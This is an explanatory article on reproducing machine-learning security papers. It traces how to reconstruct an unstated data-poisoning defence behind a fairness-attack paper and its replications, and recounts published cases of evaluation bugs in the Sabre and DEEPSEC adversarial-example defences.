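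| Stopping rule | loops that run "for t = 1, 2, …" with no end | which round of the attack supplies the result |
| Distance σ | a symbol | the target of the non-random anchoring attack |
| Preparation of the data | feature names | every distance that the filter or the attack computes |
| Coding of labels and gender | no coding for each dataset | the EOD, and which group the attack favours |

Two teams could use the same filter with the same removal fraction and still remove different people if they prepared the data differently. Filters such as L2 measure distances between lists of numbers, so each team first has to turn categories such as "race" into numbers and decide whether to put all the columns on the same scale. The features listed for Drug Consumption include an "ID" column. If the identifiers ran from 1 to 1,000 and nobody rescaled them, they would affect the distances far more than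 the personality scores, and the L2 defence would mostly discard people near the beginning and end of the file.

The influence attack changes all the features of a poisoned point, including gender. The published algorithm has no step that holds gender fixed or rounds it back to a valid value, although the paper assumes that every poisoned point belongs to one of the two groups. Moving a point towards the class average to satisfy a filter could leave it with a gender value of 0.8.

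The coding of the labels affects the EOD but not the SPD. In the lending example, reversing the labels so that +1 means "won't repay" leaves the SPD at 0.20. The EOD now compares how often the model rejects men and women who wouldn't repay. It rejected 30 of those 50 men (60%) and 45 of those 50 women (90%), so the EOD rises from 0.10 to 0.30 even though the model's decisions haven't changed.

How gender is coded affects the attack, because maximising the covariance favours whichever group is coded with the higher number. If that group starts out worse off, the attack first closes the gap and then opens one in the other direction. Since the SPD is an absolute value, a weak attack would appear to make the model fairer.

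### Three attempts at replication

All three replications were part of the 2021 ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invited teams to check papers from leading machine learning conferences. The reports appeared in May 2022 in ReScience C, a journal that publishes replications of computational research, including failed ones.

At least two of the teams came from the same master's course. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Successful FACT-AI course leads to student awards* (2022), the course runs full time for four weeks, and its students start with no research experience. Each group has its own experienced supervisor, and the replication report determines the students' grades. The course's students wrote nearly half of the reports the challenge accepted that year.

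Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, were the most critical of the paper's text. They couldn't reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the authors' code. After rewriting parts of the code and making "numerous assumptions", they obtained similar findings that supported three of the paper's five main claims. Their report won one of the challenge's Outstanding Paper Awards.

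They also found that changing the rule for stopping the attack changed how effective the attacks were. Suppose that the poisoned model has an error of 35% and an SPD of 0.2 in round 40, and an error of 30% and an SPD of 0.5 in round 70. Stopping at the greatest damage to accuracy selects round 40, while stopping at the greatest unfairness selects round 70. The same attack on fairness therefore appears weak under the first rule and strong under the second. The random anchoring attack draws new targets each round, so picking the most harmful round also means picking the targets that happened to work best.

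The team's code, *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, builds on the original code, so the work is partly a reproduction and partly a replication, as this report uses those terms. Its new scripts for preparing the three datasets code men as 0 and women as 1. With that coding, the fairness loss defined in equation (2) of the original paper favours women unless the program reverses the sign elsewhere. The documented commands run 10,000 gradient steps and use accuracy as the stopping method. They don't specify a filter, although the program may apply one by default.

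Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), whose report *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* has the same title as Tafuro and colleagues', grouped the original findings into three claims:

- The attacks make a model less fair and outperform existing attacks.
- The anchoring attack harms fairness while hardly affecting performance.
- The influence attack lets the attacker control the trade-off between harming fairness and harming performance.

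The replicators confirmed most of these claims and supplied what they call "extended errata" for the rest. In their conference presentation, they confirm that both attacks harm fairness more than competing attacks do, and that λ controls the influence attack's effect on performance. Their conclusions there don't mention the claim that anchoring hardly affects performance, so this may be the one that needed correction. Mehrabi and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that anchoring could do more harm to accuracy, as some of their own results showed, but they thought a large drop unlikely on real data.

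The same presentation gives the most specific account of the defence. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe an L2 defence and a slab defence, and they train the model on B(D_c ∪ D_p), the clean and poisoned data after filtering. Here B returns a cleaned dataset, whereas in the original algorithms it returns the feasible set. They therefore resolved the ambiguity by using Koh and colleagues' version, in which the defender can discard clean points as well as poisoned ones.

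The replicators also made a change unrelated to the defence. They used binary cross-entropy for the accuracy part of the attacker's loss, instead of the hinge loss used by Mehrabi and colleagues. Unlike hinge loss, cross-entropy never reaches zero, however far a point lies on the correct side of the boundary. For a point two units on the correct side, the hinge loss is 0 and the cross-entropy is about 0.13. For a point three units on the wrong side, they are 4 and about 3.05. The same λ therefore sets a different balance between error and unfairness in the two studies.

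Nalmpantis and colleagues released their own implementation and a list of the details that future replicators would need. They also turned the influence attack into a method for reducing bias. It identifies which group a dataset favours, reverses the sign of λ and adds points that push the model the other way. They argue that some value of λ brings the measured bias to zero and produces "a perfectly fair system". The system would be fair only by the chosen measure, because a model can approve loans for men and women at equal rates and still reject a larger share of the women who would repay than of the men who would.

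Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*, reached the harshest verdict, marked in the title by ¬, the symbol for "not". Under what appears to be a ReScience C submission template, included with *Neuroimaging Article Reexecution and Reproduction Assesment System*, authors put "[Re]" before the title of a successful replication and "[¬Re]" before that of a failed one. The journal expects authors who report a failure to document it and to have tried to contact the original authors. Only three of the 47 replication reports in that issue are labelled "[¬Re]".

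### Can the defence explain the different verdicts?

The verdicts differ less than the labels suggest. According to the template, authors fill in the title and its prefix themselves when they submit. Tafuro and colleagues supported three of five claims and found the paper insufficient on its own. They used the prefix "[Re]", but another team with similar results could reasonably have called that a failure. Nalmpantis and colleagues tested only three claims, so "most" in their report and "three out of five" in the other could describe similar findings.

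Of the gaps that might have changed the results, the stopping rule has the best evidence, because Tafuro and colleagues changed it and saw the attacks' effectiveness change. Nalmpantis and colleagues switched from hinge loss to cross-entropy and still confirmed most of the original paper's claims. Data preparation could matter as much as the stopping rule or the loss function, since it affects the model, the attack and the filter.

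The case for blaming the defence is weaker. In their abstract, Tafuro and colleagues attribute their difficulties to the paper and its code in general, without singling out the filter. Nalmpantis and colleagues confirmed most claims using L2 and slab filters and training on the filtered data, which suggests that the main findings hold against at least one reasonable choice of B. Their replication doesn't show that a different choice would have reversed those findings. At the highest poison levels, the choice may matter less than usual, because a filter fitted to a dataset that is half poison is unlikely to separate the two halves.

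Replication teams in the same series have also disagreed about other papers. In the following year's challenge, one team reported a successful replication of *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* and another reported a failed one. The same happened with *G-Mixup*, a method for augmenting graph data. Neither paper is about poisoning attacks, so teams can evidently disagree for reasons unrelated to an undisclosed defence.

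A direct test would run each attack with no filter, the L2 filter alone, the slab filter alone and both, keeping the data, loss and stopping rule fixed. It would also vary whether the defender filters clean points, and compare low and high values of ε. If, for instance, the anchoring attack lost most of its effect when the slab filter was switched on at ε = 0.1, the original result would depend on what B is. If all the versions gave similar curves, something else would have to explain the replicators' disagreements.

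## How can the defence be reconstructed from code and cited papers?

That test would show whether the choice of filter matters, but not which filter Mehrabi and colleagues used. To find that out, a team has to reconstruct B, and it should start with reading because experiments cost far more:

1. List every detail of the defence that the paper leaves open, with the plausible values of each.
2. Read the commands in the repository's README, the file of instructions that comes with the code.
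3. Follow the relevant options through the program to the functions that build the feasible set and move points back into it.
4. Find the code that the authors inherited and compare it with theirs.
5. Use the cited papers to define whatever the code names.
6. Run the remaining candidates and compare the results with the published figures.
7. Ask the authors about anything still open.

The reconstruction below is based on the README files and the papers. Steps 3 and 4 need the source files and have not been done, so the removal fraction and the role of the L2 defence are still unknown.

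### Listing the candidates

Mehrabi and colleagues take the idea of a feasible set from Koh and colleagues, so the five filters that Koh and colleagues used are the natural candidates for B. A sixth candidate is the combination of the L2 and slab filters that Steinhardt and colleagues used. The two earlier papers also give two candidate removal fractions, 5% and 30%.

The program could fit the filter to the clean and poisoned data together or to the clean data alone. The algorithm listings of Mehrabi and colleagues use both together, but the fairness code is derived from earlier code by Koh, and Koh and colleagues often fitted the filter to clean data alone as a shortcut while crafting their attacks. The defender also may or may not filter the clean data before training.

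Six filters, two removal fractions, two choices of data to fit and two treatments of the clean data make 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible experiments. Testing them all on each combination of the paper's three attacks and three datasets would take 48 × 3 × 3 = 432 runs, even with a single poison level and one random draw per run.

The true number of possibilities is larger, because a removal fraction could be 10% or 1%, the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters have another setting, and a researcher could use one filter to craft the attack and another to test it. The count is still useful for deciding what to look for first. Learning which filter the authors used would eliminate five-sixths of the list, while learning any other detail would only halve it.

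### What the example commands settle

The README by Mehrabi and colleagues gives three commands, one for each attack. All three run the program `run_gradient_em_attack.py` on German Credit with ε = 0.1 and include the option `--use_slab`. If the option does what its name suggests, the filter is either slab alone or slab with L2, which rules out the other four filters and reduces the 48 candidates to 16. If the program also fits the filter to the mixture, as in the published algorithms, 8 remain.

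The evidence covers only those three commands. The README has no commands for COMPAS, Drug Consumption or any other value of ε, only a note that another dataset can replace the example. It also has no commands for the two older attacks in the paper's comparison. If those attacks were run against a different filter, the comparison would partly measure the difference between filters.

The commands help with some of the paper's other gaps. The published loops have no stopping condition, but each command sets `--total_grad_iter` to 10,000, which appears to be the maximum number of rounds. If so, the random anchoring attack would have up to 10,000 chances to draw a harmful set of targets.

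The commands also give the gender column as number 36. Python counts from zero, so the prepared data must have at least 37 columns, although German Credit has only 20 attributes. The authors probably split each categorical attribute into several columns, with a 1 in the column for the person's category and a 0 in the others. Under this coding, two people who differ only in one categorical attribute are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If a single column held the categories as the numbers 1 to 5, the same two people could be anywhere from 1 to 4 apart. A replicator who chose the second coding would therefore change the distances that the L2 defence uses.

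Another option, `--em_iter 0`, may concern the defence, though its name alone can't establish what it does. "EM" usually stands for expectation–maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two kinds of step. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe the influence attack this way, as alternating between training the model on the filtered data and moving the poisoned points. If `--em_iter` sets how many times the program refits the filter, 0 could mean that it fits the filter once and never refits it. The published algorithm refits the filter after every round, and this difference could change the attack at high values of ε.

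### Following the slab option through the code

An argument parser is the code that reads the options a user types and fills in defaults for the rest. Here it would show whether the defence has other options, such as a threshold or a switch for L2, and what their defaults are. A quick way to start is to run the program with `-h`, which normally prints a list of options.

After that, a reader has to find every place where the program uses the slab setting. The most important is probably the projection, the step that moves a rejected point to the nearest permitted position. It might look like this invented fragment:

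```
limits = [distance_to_average(x) <= radius]
if use_slab:
    limits.append(slab_score(x) <= width)
x = nearest_permitted_point(x, limits)
```

Here the L2 limit always applies, and `--use_slab` adds a second limit. A small change to the code would make the option replace the L2 limit instead, and the three commands in the README would look the same. A reader can therefore tell "slab" from "L2 and slab" only by reading the code.

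The slab defence alone limits the attacker in only one direction, which is a reason to expect that L2 is on. In the earlier example, with class averages at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), a poisoned point at (1, 1000) with the label +1 has a slab score of 4, under the threshold of 8. An influence attack that runs for thousands of rounds could keep pushing its points outward, and an author who plotted the results would probably notice. This argument is only one from plausibility and does not show what the program contains.

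The same search should answer four other questions:

- Does the function that fits the filter receive the clean data or the mixture?
- Does the program call it once or in every round?
- Is the threshold a fixed number or a percentile, and does each class have its own?
- Does the program discard any clean points before it trains the model and measures the result?

Percentile thresholds in code are easy to misread. Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile, which keeps 70% of the points and removes 30%. A reader who found "70" in code and mistook it for the percentage to remove would build a filter that removes 70% of the points.

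Someone who can run the program but can't follow its source code can measure the filter. Poisoned points tend to gather at the edge of the feasible set, so their scores show where the edge is. Suppose that, after an influence attack, many of the poisoned points labelled +1 have a slab score of 8.0 and none scores higher. If 19 of the 380 clean points in that class score above 8.0, the filter removes 5% of them. If the poisoned points' L2 scores also cluster at one value, an L2 limit is probably active, even if it isn't listed among the program's options.

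The scores don't show whether a limit exists if no poisoned point comes near it. The team also has to calculate the scores from the same class averages as the program, or the limit will look blurred. The result describes the filter that constrained the attack, so it doesn't show whether a defender later ran a filter over the clean data.

Getting the program to run also takes some work, because the README requires Python 3.6 and old versions of several libraries, mostly given as ranges. One of these libraries, cvxpy, solves convex optimisation problems, in which the permitted region has no dents or gaps. Projection onto an L2 ball, a slab or their overlap is a convex problem, but projection onto the region that a nearest-neighbour filter accepts usually isn't, because that region consists of separate patches around the training points. The presence of cvxpy is therefore evidence against the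 nearest-neighbour filter, though weak, because the library could be left over from the inherited code.

### Why the replicators' commands look different

In *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Tafuro and colleagues built on the original program and kept its name, so a reader can compare their commands with the original ones option by option. Their README also uses German Credit for its examples.

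| Option | Mehrabi and colleagues | Tafuro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| `--use_slab` | included | left out |
| `--em_iter` | 0 | left out |
| `--total_grad_iter` | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| `--epsilon` | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| `--lamb` (the weight λ) | left out | 1, for the influence attack |
| `--sensitive_feature_idx` (the gender column) | 36 | 0 |
| `--sensitive_attr_filename` | a file of group labels | left out |
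| `--stopping_method` | left out | accuracy |

`--use_slab` may be missing from the README examples for at least three reasons. In Python programs, an option that takes no value is usually off unless the user types it. If Tafuro and colleagues kept that default, their example commands run without the slab defence, and the replicators tested a different B from the one in those examples. Tafuro and colleagues may instead have changed the default so that slab is always on, which would make the option unnecessary. Or the examples may be simplified versions of the commands that produced the published results.

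Two files could show which of these explanations is right. The argument parser shows the default, and `run_experiments.py`, which retrains all the models from scratch, shows the settings for the full set of experiments. The script is the better guide to the replication's results because using it doesn't require assuming that a README example matches the reported runs.

The replicators also left out the `--em_iter` option, so its default is worth checking along with the slab default. If it isn't 0, the two programs may refit the filter on different schedules even if both use slab.

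The change in the gender column shows that the teams arranged their data differently. Moving a column doesn't change any distances, but if the replicators' new preparation scripts also scale or split the attributes differently, the same slab filter would reject different people's records. The replicators supply their processed data and an environment file that fixes the library versions, so others can at least rerun the replication exactly. They also supply trained models, so readers can check the reported numbers without repeating the attacks.

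The other replications can provide further evidence about the defence. The journal's records for Nalmpantis and colleagues and Kirca and colleagues each link to a code repository and a public review page. The repository of Kirca and colleagues is especially worth checking because theirs is the report labelled a failure. If their program used the same filter and threshold as the other two programs, the undisclosed defence would be unlikely to explain the disagreement.

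However, agreement among repositories isn't independent confirmation. Nalmpantis and colleagues describe both an L2 and a slab defence on their poster, but don't explain how they identified them. If they read the original program, the poster would be good evidence that it contains both filters. If they relied on the paper by Koh and colleagues, whose illustration of the defences they reproduce, the poster would show only that another team made the same reasonable guess. The poster also doesn't state whether a point has to pass both filters. The team's full report, which they describe as outlining all the missing details, is the obvious place to check.

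### Inherited code and cited papers

Comparing a program with the code it was adapted from, using a standard diff tool, shows which decisions the authors made and which they kept. If the lines that set the threshold are identical, Mehrabi and colleagues probably kept a value that Koh had chosen for another dataset. If the lines differ, someone changed them on purpose, and the fairness experiments likely used the new value.

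It can be difficult to identify the earlier code that a program was adapted from. According to the fairness program's README, the code builds on work "developed by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in 2017". The README lists two papers for users to cite, the 2017 paper by Koh and Liang on influence functions, which trace a model's predictions back to its training data, and the 2018 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang on data poisoning. The slab option belongs with the poisoning work, so the program may descend from the later code, which could contain parts of the earlier code and its licence. A team that compared the program only with the influence-function code might conclude that Mehrabi and colleagues had written the slab filter themselves.

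Once the team has the right ancestor, three settings besides the threshold are worth checking. The first is the regularisation strength, which was 0.09 in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. The second is their tighter L2 limit, which allows for the rounding of word counts. German Credit has no word counts, so inheriting that limit would shrink the feasible set needlessly. The third is the list of filters that limited the attack during its search. A basic form of their influence attack kept the points inside both the L2 and slab limits. If the fairness code does the same, B would be the combination of the two.

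The cited papers can then provide definitions for the filters named in the code. For the slab filter, a team can compare the published formula with the function in the code to see whether they match.

A reconstruction should use the version of a cited paper that existed when the authors wrote their code. The poisoning paper by Koh and colleagues first appeared in November 2018, and its revised version appeared in December 2021, a year after the fairness paper by Mehrabi and colleagues. A setting that appears only in the revision can't have guided Mehrabi and colleagues unless they learned of it another way.

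Even with the right versions, most of the settings remain uncertain, because the two earlier papers disagree on the removal fraction and on whether to combine L2 and slab. Both leave the clean data unfiltered when they analyse the attack, which supports reading Mehrabi and colleagues' equation (1) as an inherited simplification. This doesn't show whether Mehrabi and colleagues filtered the clean data before measuring accuracy and fairness.

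### Testing the remaining candidates

The easiest experiment is to run the released program with the README settings and compare the result with the published plots for German Credit at ε = 0.1. If they match, the team can turn off the slab option and run the program again. A clear change in the result would support the view that the published experiments used slab. If the result stayed the same, the team couldn't tell from this comparison whether slab was used and would need other evidence.

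Some experiments separate the candidates better than others:

| Open detail | Useful experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slab on or off | anchoring attack, ε = 0.1 | slab rejects many copies with reversed labels, while L2 may accept them |
| L2 on or off | influence attack, slab on | without L2, the points can move very far from the data |
| Filter fitted to clean data or to the mixture | either attack, ε = 1 | poison moves the class averages substantially |
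| Clean data filtered or not | no poison | any change comes from removing real people |

The anchoring attack would be a poor choice for the L2 question because nothing in it pushes the poisoned points far from the people whose data they copy.

Chance can blur these comparisons. Suppose a test set contains 140 men and 60 women, and the model predicts +1 for about half of each group. The standard error of the statistical parity difference (SPD), before taking its absolute value, is then

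√(0.25/140 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.08.

If a replicator splits the people into training and test sets differently from the authors, a gap of 0.05 between two curves means little. Using the authors' data file and split removes much of this variation. The random anchoring attack still needs several runs because each run draws different targets.

A long list of candidates also makes accidental matches likely. If each of 47 wrong candidates had a 10% chance of coming close to a published curve, about five of them would do so. Requiring a match on all three datasets would reduce the expected number to 47 × 0.1³, or about 0.05, if the matches were independent. They wouldn't be entirely independent, since a filter that behaves like the true one on German Credit may well do so on COMPAS too. Even so, a team can guard against accidental matches by choosing its candidate on one dataset and checking it on the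 other two.

The published results are plots, so the team has to estimate the values from the images, which adds some error. A larger problem is that other details besides the defence are unknown, and a different stopping rule could move a curve as much as a different filter. With two possible stopping rules and two ways of preparing the data, the original 48 candidates become 192, and several quite different combinations might fit. Running the authors' code avoids much of this problem because it keeps the other details fixed. A team that works only from its own code may reproduce every curve and still have the wrong filter.

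If several filters produce the same curves under otherwise identical conditions, the team can't tell which one the authors used. The choice also matters less for those results, because any of the filters would have led to the same finding.

### Asking the authors

The README includes an email address for questions. Writing to the authors comes last in the procedure mainly because the earlier steps make it possible to ask something specific. "Which defence did you use?" invites the answer "the slab defence", which the README already suggests. These questions would settle more:

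- Did every experiment in the figures use `--use_slab`, including those on COMPAS and Drug Consumption and those with the two older attacks?
- Was there an L2 limit as well?
- What share of each class fell outside the feasible set?
- Did you remove clean points before training the final model?

It would help to ask for saved output or the scripts that produced the figures. The paper dates from 2020, and a log file from that time is better evidence than an author's memory of a threshold six years later. The team should also record an author's answer separately from what it read in the code, so that others can see which claims they can check.

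There is some reason to expect a reply. Before submitting their paper on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences they had broken and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't respond to the first message. These researchers had more at stake than someone asked about a setting, although a claim that a defence is broken may also get a faster answer.

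### How firm each detail is

Grading each detail of a reconstructed defence by its source shows readers which details are documented and which are guesses. Without grades, a sentence such as "we used the slab defence with 5% removal" presents a documented fact and a guess as equally certain. Four grades are enough for most purposes: stated in the paper, read in the code or its instructions, inherited from a cited work, or assumed. The grades for the fairness-poisoning paper are currently as follows.

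| Detail | Best available answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A filter limits the poisoned points | yes | stated in the paper |
| Data used to fit the filter | clean and poisoned data together | stated in the paper, not yet checked in the code |
| Slab in the three example commands | on | read in the README |
| Slab in all other experiments | on | assumed |
| Formula for the slab score | distance along the line between the averages, times the gap | inherited from Koh and colleagues |
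| L2 limit | on, together with slab | assumed, with support from Koh and colleagues and from Nalmpantis and colleagues |
| Removal fraction | 5% of each class | assumed, following Koh and colleagues |
| Clean data before final training | unfiltered | assumed, because the paper's equation and its description conflict |
| Maximum number of rounds | 10,000 | read in the README, for the example commands |

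The most likely reconstruction is therefore a combined L2 and slab filter, but only the slab filter has direct support, and only for German Credit at ε = 0.1. The 5% removal fraction is the least certain part. Nothing in the README or the paper supports it, and the only argument for it is that the paper cited for the feasible set used that figure.

A grade can change as the work continues. Reading the projection function could change the L2 limit's grade from "assumed" to "read in the code" within minutes. If the function matches the one in the earlier poisoning code line for line, the entry should include both the new grade and the match, since the fairness authors may never have considered the setting.

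A replicator can also use the grades to decide how to use computing time. It would be more useful to vary the filter's three assumed settings than to test whether the example commands use slab, which there is little point in checking. The three settings are L2 on or off, 5% or 30% removal, and clean data filtered or unfiltered. If the attacks remain effective in all eight combinations, the missing details don't threaten the paper's main finding.

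### How the steps change for evasion

An evasion attack does not change the training data, so there is no feasible set to trace. The defence could be a step that transforms each input, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, an unusual component inside the model, or adversarial training. A reader should begin with the function that turns an input into a prediction and note every step it performs.

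Adversarial training is the exception because it leaves no visible step in that function. The defended model can have the same structure as an undefended one and differ only in its weights. To identify the defence, the reader has to find the training script or the source from which the authors downloaded the model. The script should also show which attack generated the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model trained against a weak attack won't resist stronger ones.

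Tramèr and colleagues provide the best model for the rest of the work. For each defence, they first read the paper and looked for reasons why the defence might fail. They then studied the source code to develop further hypotheses, built an attack to test them, and revised the attack based on what went wrong. A reconstruction follows the same cycle of reading, guessing and testing, but its aim is to identify a defence the paper leaves unnamed rather than to break a named one.

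Reconstructing a defence can depend on knowing a single setting, as k-winners-take-all shows. Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, and this defence keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which numbers are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker. The value of k is a fixed share, γ, of the number of outputs in the layer. In a layer with 1,000 outputs, k is 100 if γ is 0.1 and 200 if γ is 0.2. Someone who found the function in a repository would know the kind of defence but would still need γ to rebuild it.

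The code can also show whether the attacker knew about the defence. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1. An attacker who ignores the rounding might raise a pixel from 0.61 to 0.64, but both values round to 0.6. Raising it to 0.66 would work better, because that rounds to 0.7. But rounding has no useful gradient, so an attacker who wants to account for it needs a substitute gradient.

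A common solution is to run the real defence when calculating the prediction and replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues call this BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). For a step that cleans up an input, the approximation can simply return the input unchanged. If an attack program contains such a replacement, the attack was probably adaptive. If the program searches for adversarial examples on a plain model and adds the rounding only when it scores them, the attacker worked without knowledge of the defence.

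Randomised defences leave a similar clue, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. If the attack does this, the reader has to recover the number of draws as well as the defence.

Complicated defences may not need a complete reconstruction. Tramèr and colleagues found that often only one or two components mattered, and for six of the thirteen defences they focused their attack on those components. A team that only wants to know whether an attack's success is plausible can rebuild those first, but matching a published number requires recovering all of the components.

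Matching numbers is harder for evasion attacks because accuracy depends on the strength of both the attack and the defence. If a paper reports that a defended model classified 60% of altered inputs correctly, the defence and attack could both be strong or both be weak. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every defence they tested below what its creators had reported, so a replicator who rebuilt a defence correctly but used a better attack would get a lower number than the paper's. It's therefore safer to test candidate defences with the paper's attack code, including its number of steps and maximum alteration.

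The attacker's goal must also match the one in the attack paper. A targeted attack tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues note that attack papers usually use targeted attacks, which are harder, and defence papers use untargeted ones. A replicator who takes a defence from its original paper may also copy that paper's untargeted test. The attack would then succeed more often than in the attack paper, and the replicator might reject the correct defence as too weak.

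All of this requires the code. Every defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied had source code that was public or available on request, partly because they chose recent papers from leading conferences. An attack paper's repository may contain the attack but omit the defended model. The reader can then search the attack code for traces of the defence, such as a BPDA replacement or a loop over random draws, and ask the authors for the model.

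## When does released code give the wrong answer?

Reconstruction from code assumes that the repository still holds the defence behind the published numbers. The authors may have rewritten that defence since, or built their own version of someone else's and kept the original name. A repository can also contain the right functions but not the settings the authors used, and after a few years the code may not run at all.

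### A defence that changed after publication

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposes a defence against adversarial examples that filters noise out of an image before it is classified. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken more than 30 published defences, broke three successive versions of Sabre's code, each time by changing a single line.

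The published results looked wrong even without the code. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a figure showing over 60% accuracy on MNIST with all ten handwritten digits. The attacker in that test could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. A classifier can't tell identical images apart, so its accuracy can't exceed about 10%.

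The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. The authors explained that their defence had removed noise from the inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that left the images unchanged would have lowered accuracy more than the attacks they used.

The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, gives the robust accuracy, meaning the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, for each version:

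| Version of the code | What the authors had changed | Carlini's one-line change | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | nothing yet | removed a BPDA wrapper from the input filter | 0% |
| Second release | added a step that rounds pixel values | added a BPDA wrapper to the rounding | below baseline levels |
| Third release, late May 2024 | a patch of about 300 lines | disabled one line during the attack | 0% |

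A BPDA wrapper gives the attacker a substitute gradient, which helps only against a step that has no usable gradient of its own. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, so the substitute sent the attack in the wrong direction. The second release needed a wrapper for its rounding step, but its evaluation did not include one.

Carlini's post includes the line of code that sets how coarsely the new step in the second release rounds pixels. The line depends on a setting called `eps`, presumably the largest change that the attacker may make to a pixel. If `eps` is 0.08 or more, the code rounds every pixel to 0 or 1; otherwise, it rounds to the nearest tenth. At 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, and rounding reverses both changes. MNIST images consist mostly of pure black or white pixels, so rounding alone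 could undo most of an attack. A reader who rebuilt Sabre from the paper would have missed this step.

Rounding is much less effective on photographs, because a small change can push many of their intermediate shades to the next tenth. This may be why the reply to the second attack said the fix still needed adjusting for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

That adjustment took a long time to appear. Carlini emailed the authors six times over six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but received neither code nor a description. He published his attack on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, and the third release followed about three weeks later. The paper did not describe the changes in that release either.

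According to Carlini, the authors said that their first release was incomplete, and that they left the rounding out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to their method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini replied that either the rounding is unnecessary, in which case the defence is insecure without it, or it is necessary, in which case the paper should have described it. The 0% result for the first release supports his argument. Authors can reasonably leave out a detail that hardly affects the results, but not one they then rely on to answer an attack.

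The account of the correspondence comes from one side, but anyone can check the first two attacks, because Carlini published them as exact edits to a file called `model.py`. Each edit includes an identifier that the version-control program Git computes from the file's contents, `b8ae9f8` for the first release and `319aebd` for the second. These identifiers help anyone reconstructing a defence later to find the right version. An attack paper from the summer of 2024 that reported success "against Sabre" could have tested any of three defences. A reader who downloaded the latest code would get the third, which might not have existed when the experiments were run.

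### A familiar name on a different defence

Code can also mislead if it implements a well-known defence incorrectly. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) is a platform that reimplements many published attacks and defences in a common format so that researchers can compare them. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of its attacks and one of its defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

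The defence was PGD adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues introduced. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps and returns to the permitted range whenever it leaves it. Here it finds a harmful change δ to each training image, and the method minimises the average of

max ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), taken over every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε,

where ℓ is the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x with label y. The DEEPSEC version differed in its loss, its model and its training time:

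| | Madry and colleagues' method | DEEPSEC version |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | altered images only | altered and unaltered images |
| Model | large | small |
| Passes through the MNIST training data | 83 | 20 |

DEEPSEC's tests ranked this defence below a simpler form of adversarial training, contradicting earlier work. Carlini thinks the changes may be the reason.

In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), a discussion that Carlini opened on the platform's code page, the DEEPSEC team admitted that they had "carelessly mixed" unaltered and adversarial images and promised to fix it, but they doubted that the mistake had weakened the defence. The permitted alterations include no change at all (δ = 0), so they considered the unaltered images useless but harmless extra data.

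Training on a mix of unaltered and altered images can favour a less robust model. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 1.0 on altered ones, while model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.8. Training on altered images alone favours B, which has the lower loss on them. If both kinds of image count equally, A has an average loss of 0.55 and B has 0.65, so training favours A, the less robust model. Aleksander Madry, one of the method's creators, confirmed in the discussion that his group had found mixing to make models less robust.

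The team said it had chosen the small model and short training deliberately. It had given every defence the same model and number of training passes because it thought the comparison would otherwise be unfair. Carlini objected that Madry and colleagues had presented the need for a larger model as one of their main findings, so a version with a small model shouldn't carry the method's name. Madry wrote that a fixed model and training time could make for a valid comparison, but that the team would then have to retune the method's other settings and shouldn't draw broad conclusions from a setup that could severely weaken one of the defences.

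Madry's position seems right, and the name causes the problem. It would have been legitimate to test "adversarial training with a small model and 20 passes", but readers will take a result labelled "PGD adversarial training" as evidence about the published method.

Errors in the attacks, by contrast, made defences look stronger. In DEEPSEC's results, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel in a single step, fooled the undefended MNIST model 30.4% of the time. Carlini's own version fooled the same model 66% of the time. For another attack, JSMA, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% with an existing implementation. If the defence and the attack are both too weak, the errors may partly cancel, so the final number can be plausible even when both are wrong.

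Chance can also hide such errors. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2 ≈ 9.6 points. A replicator who ran the code once with each of two candidate settings could see a 15-point gap from chance alone.

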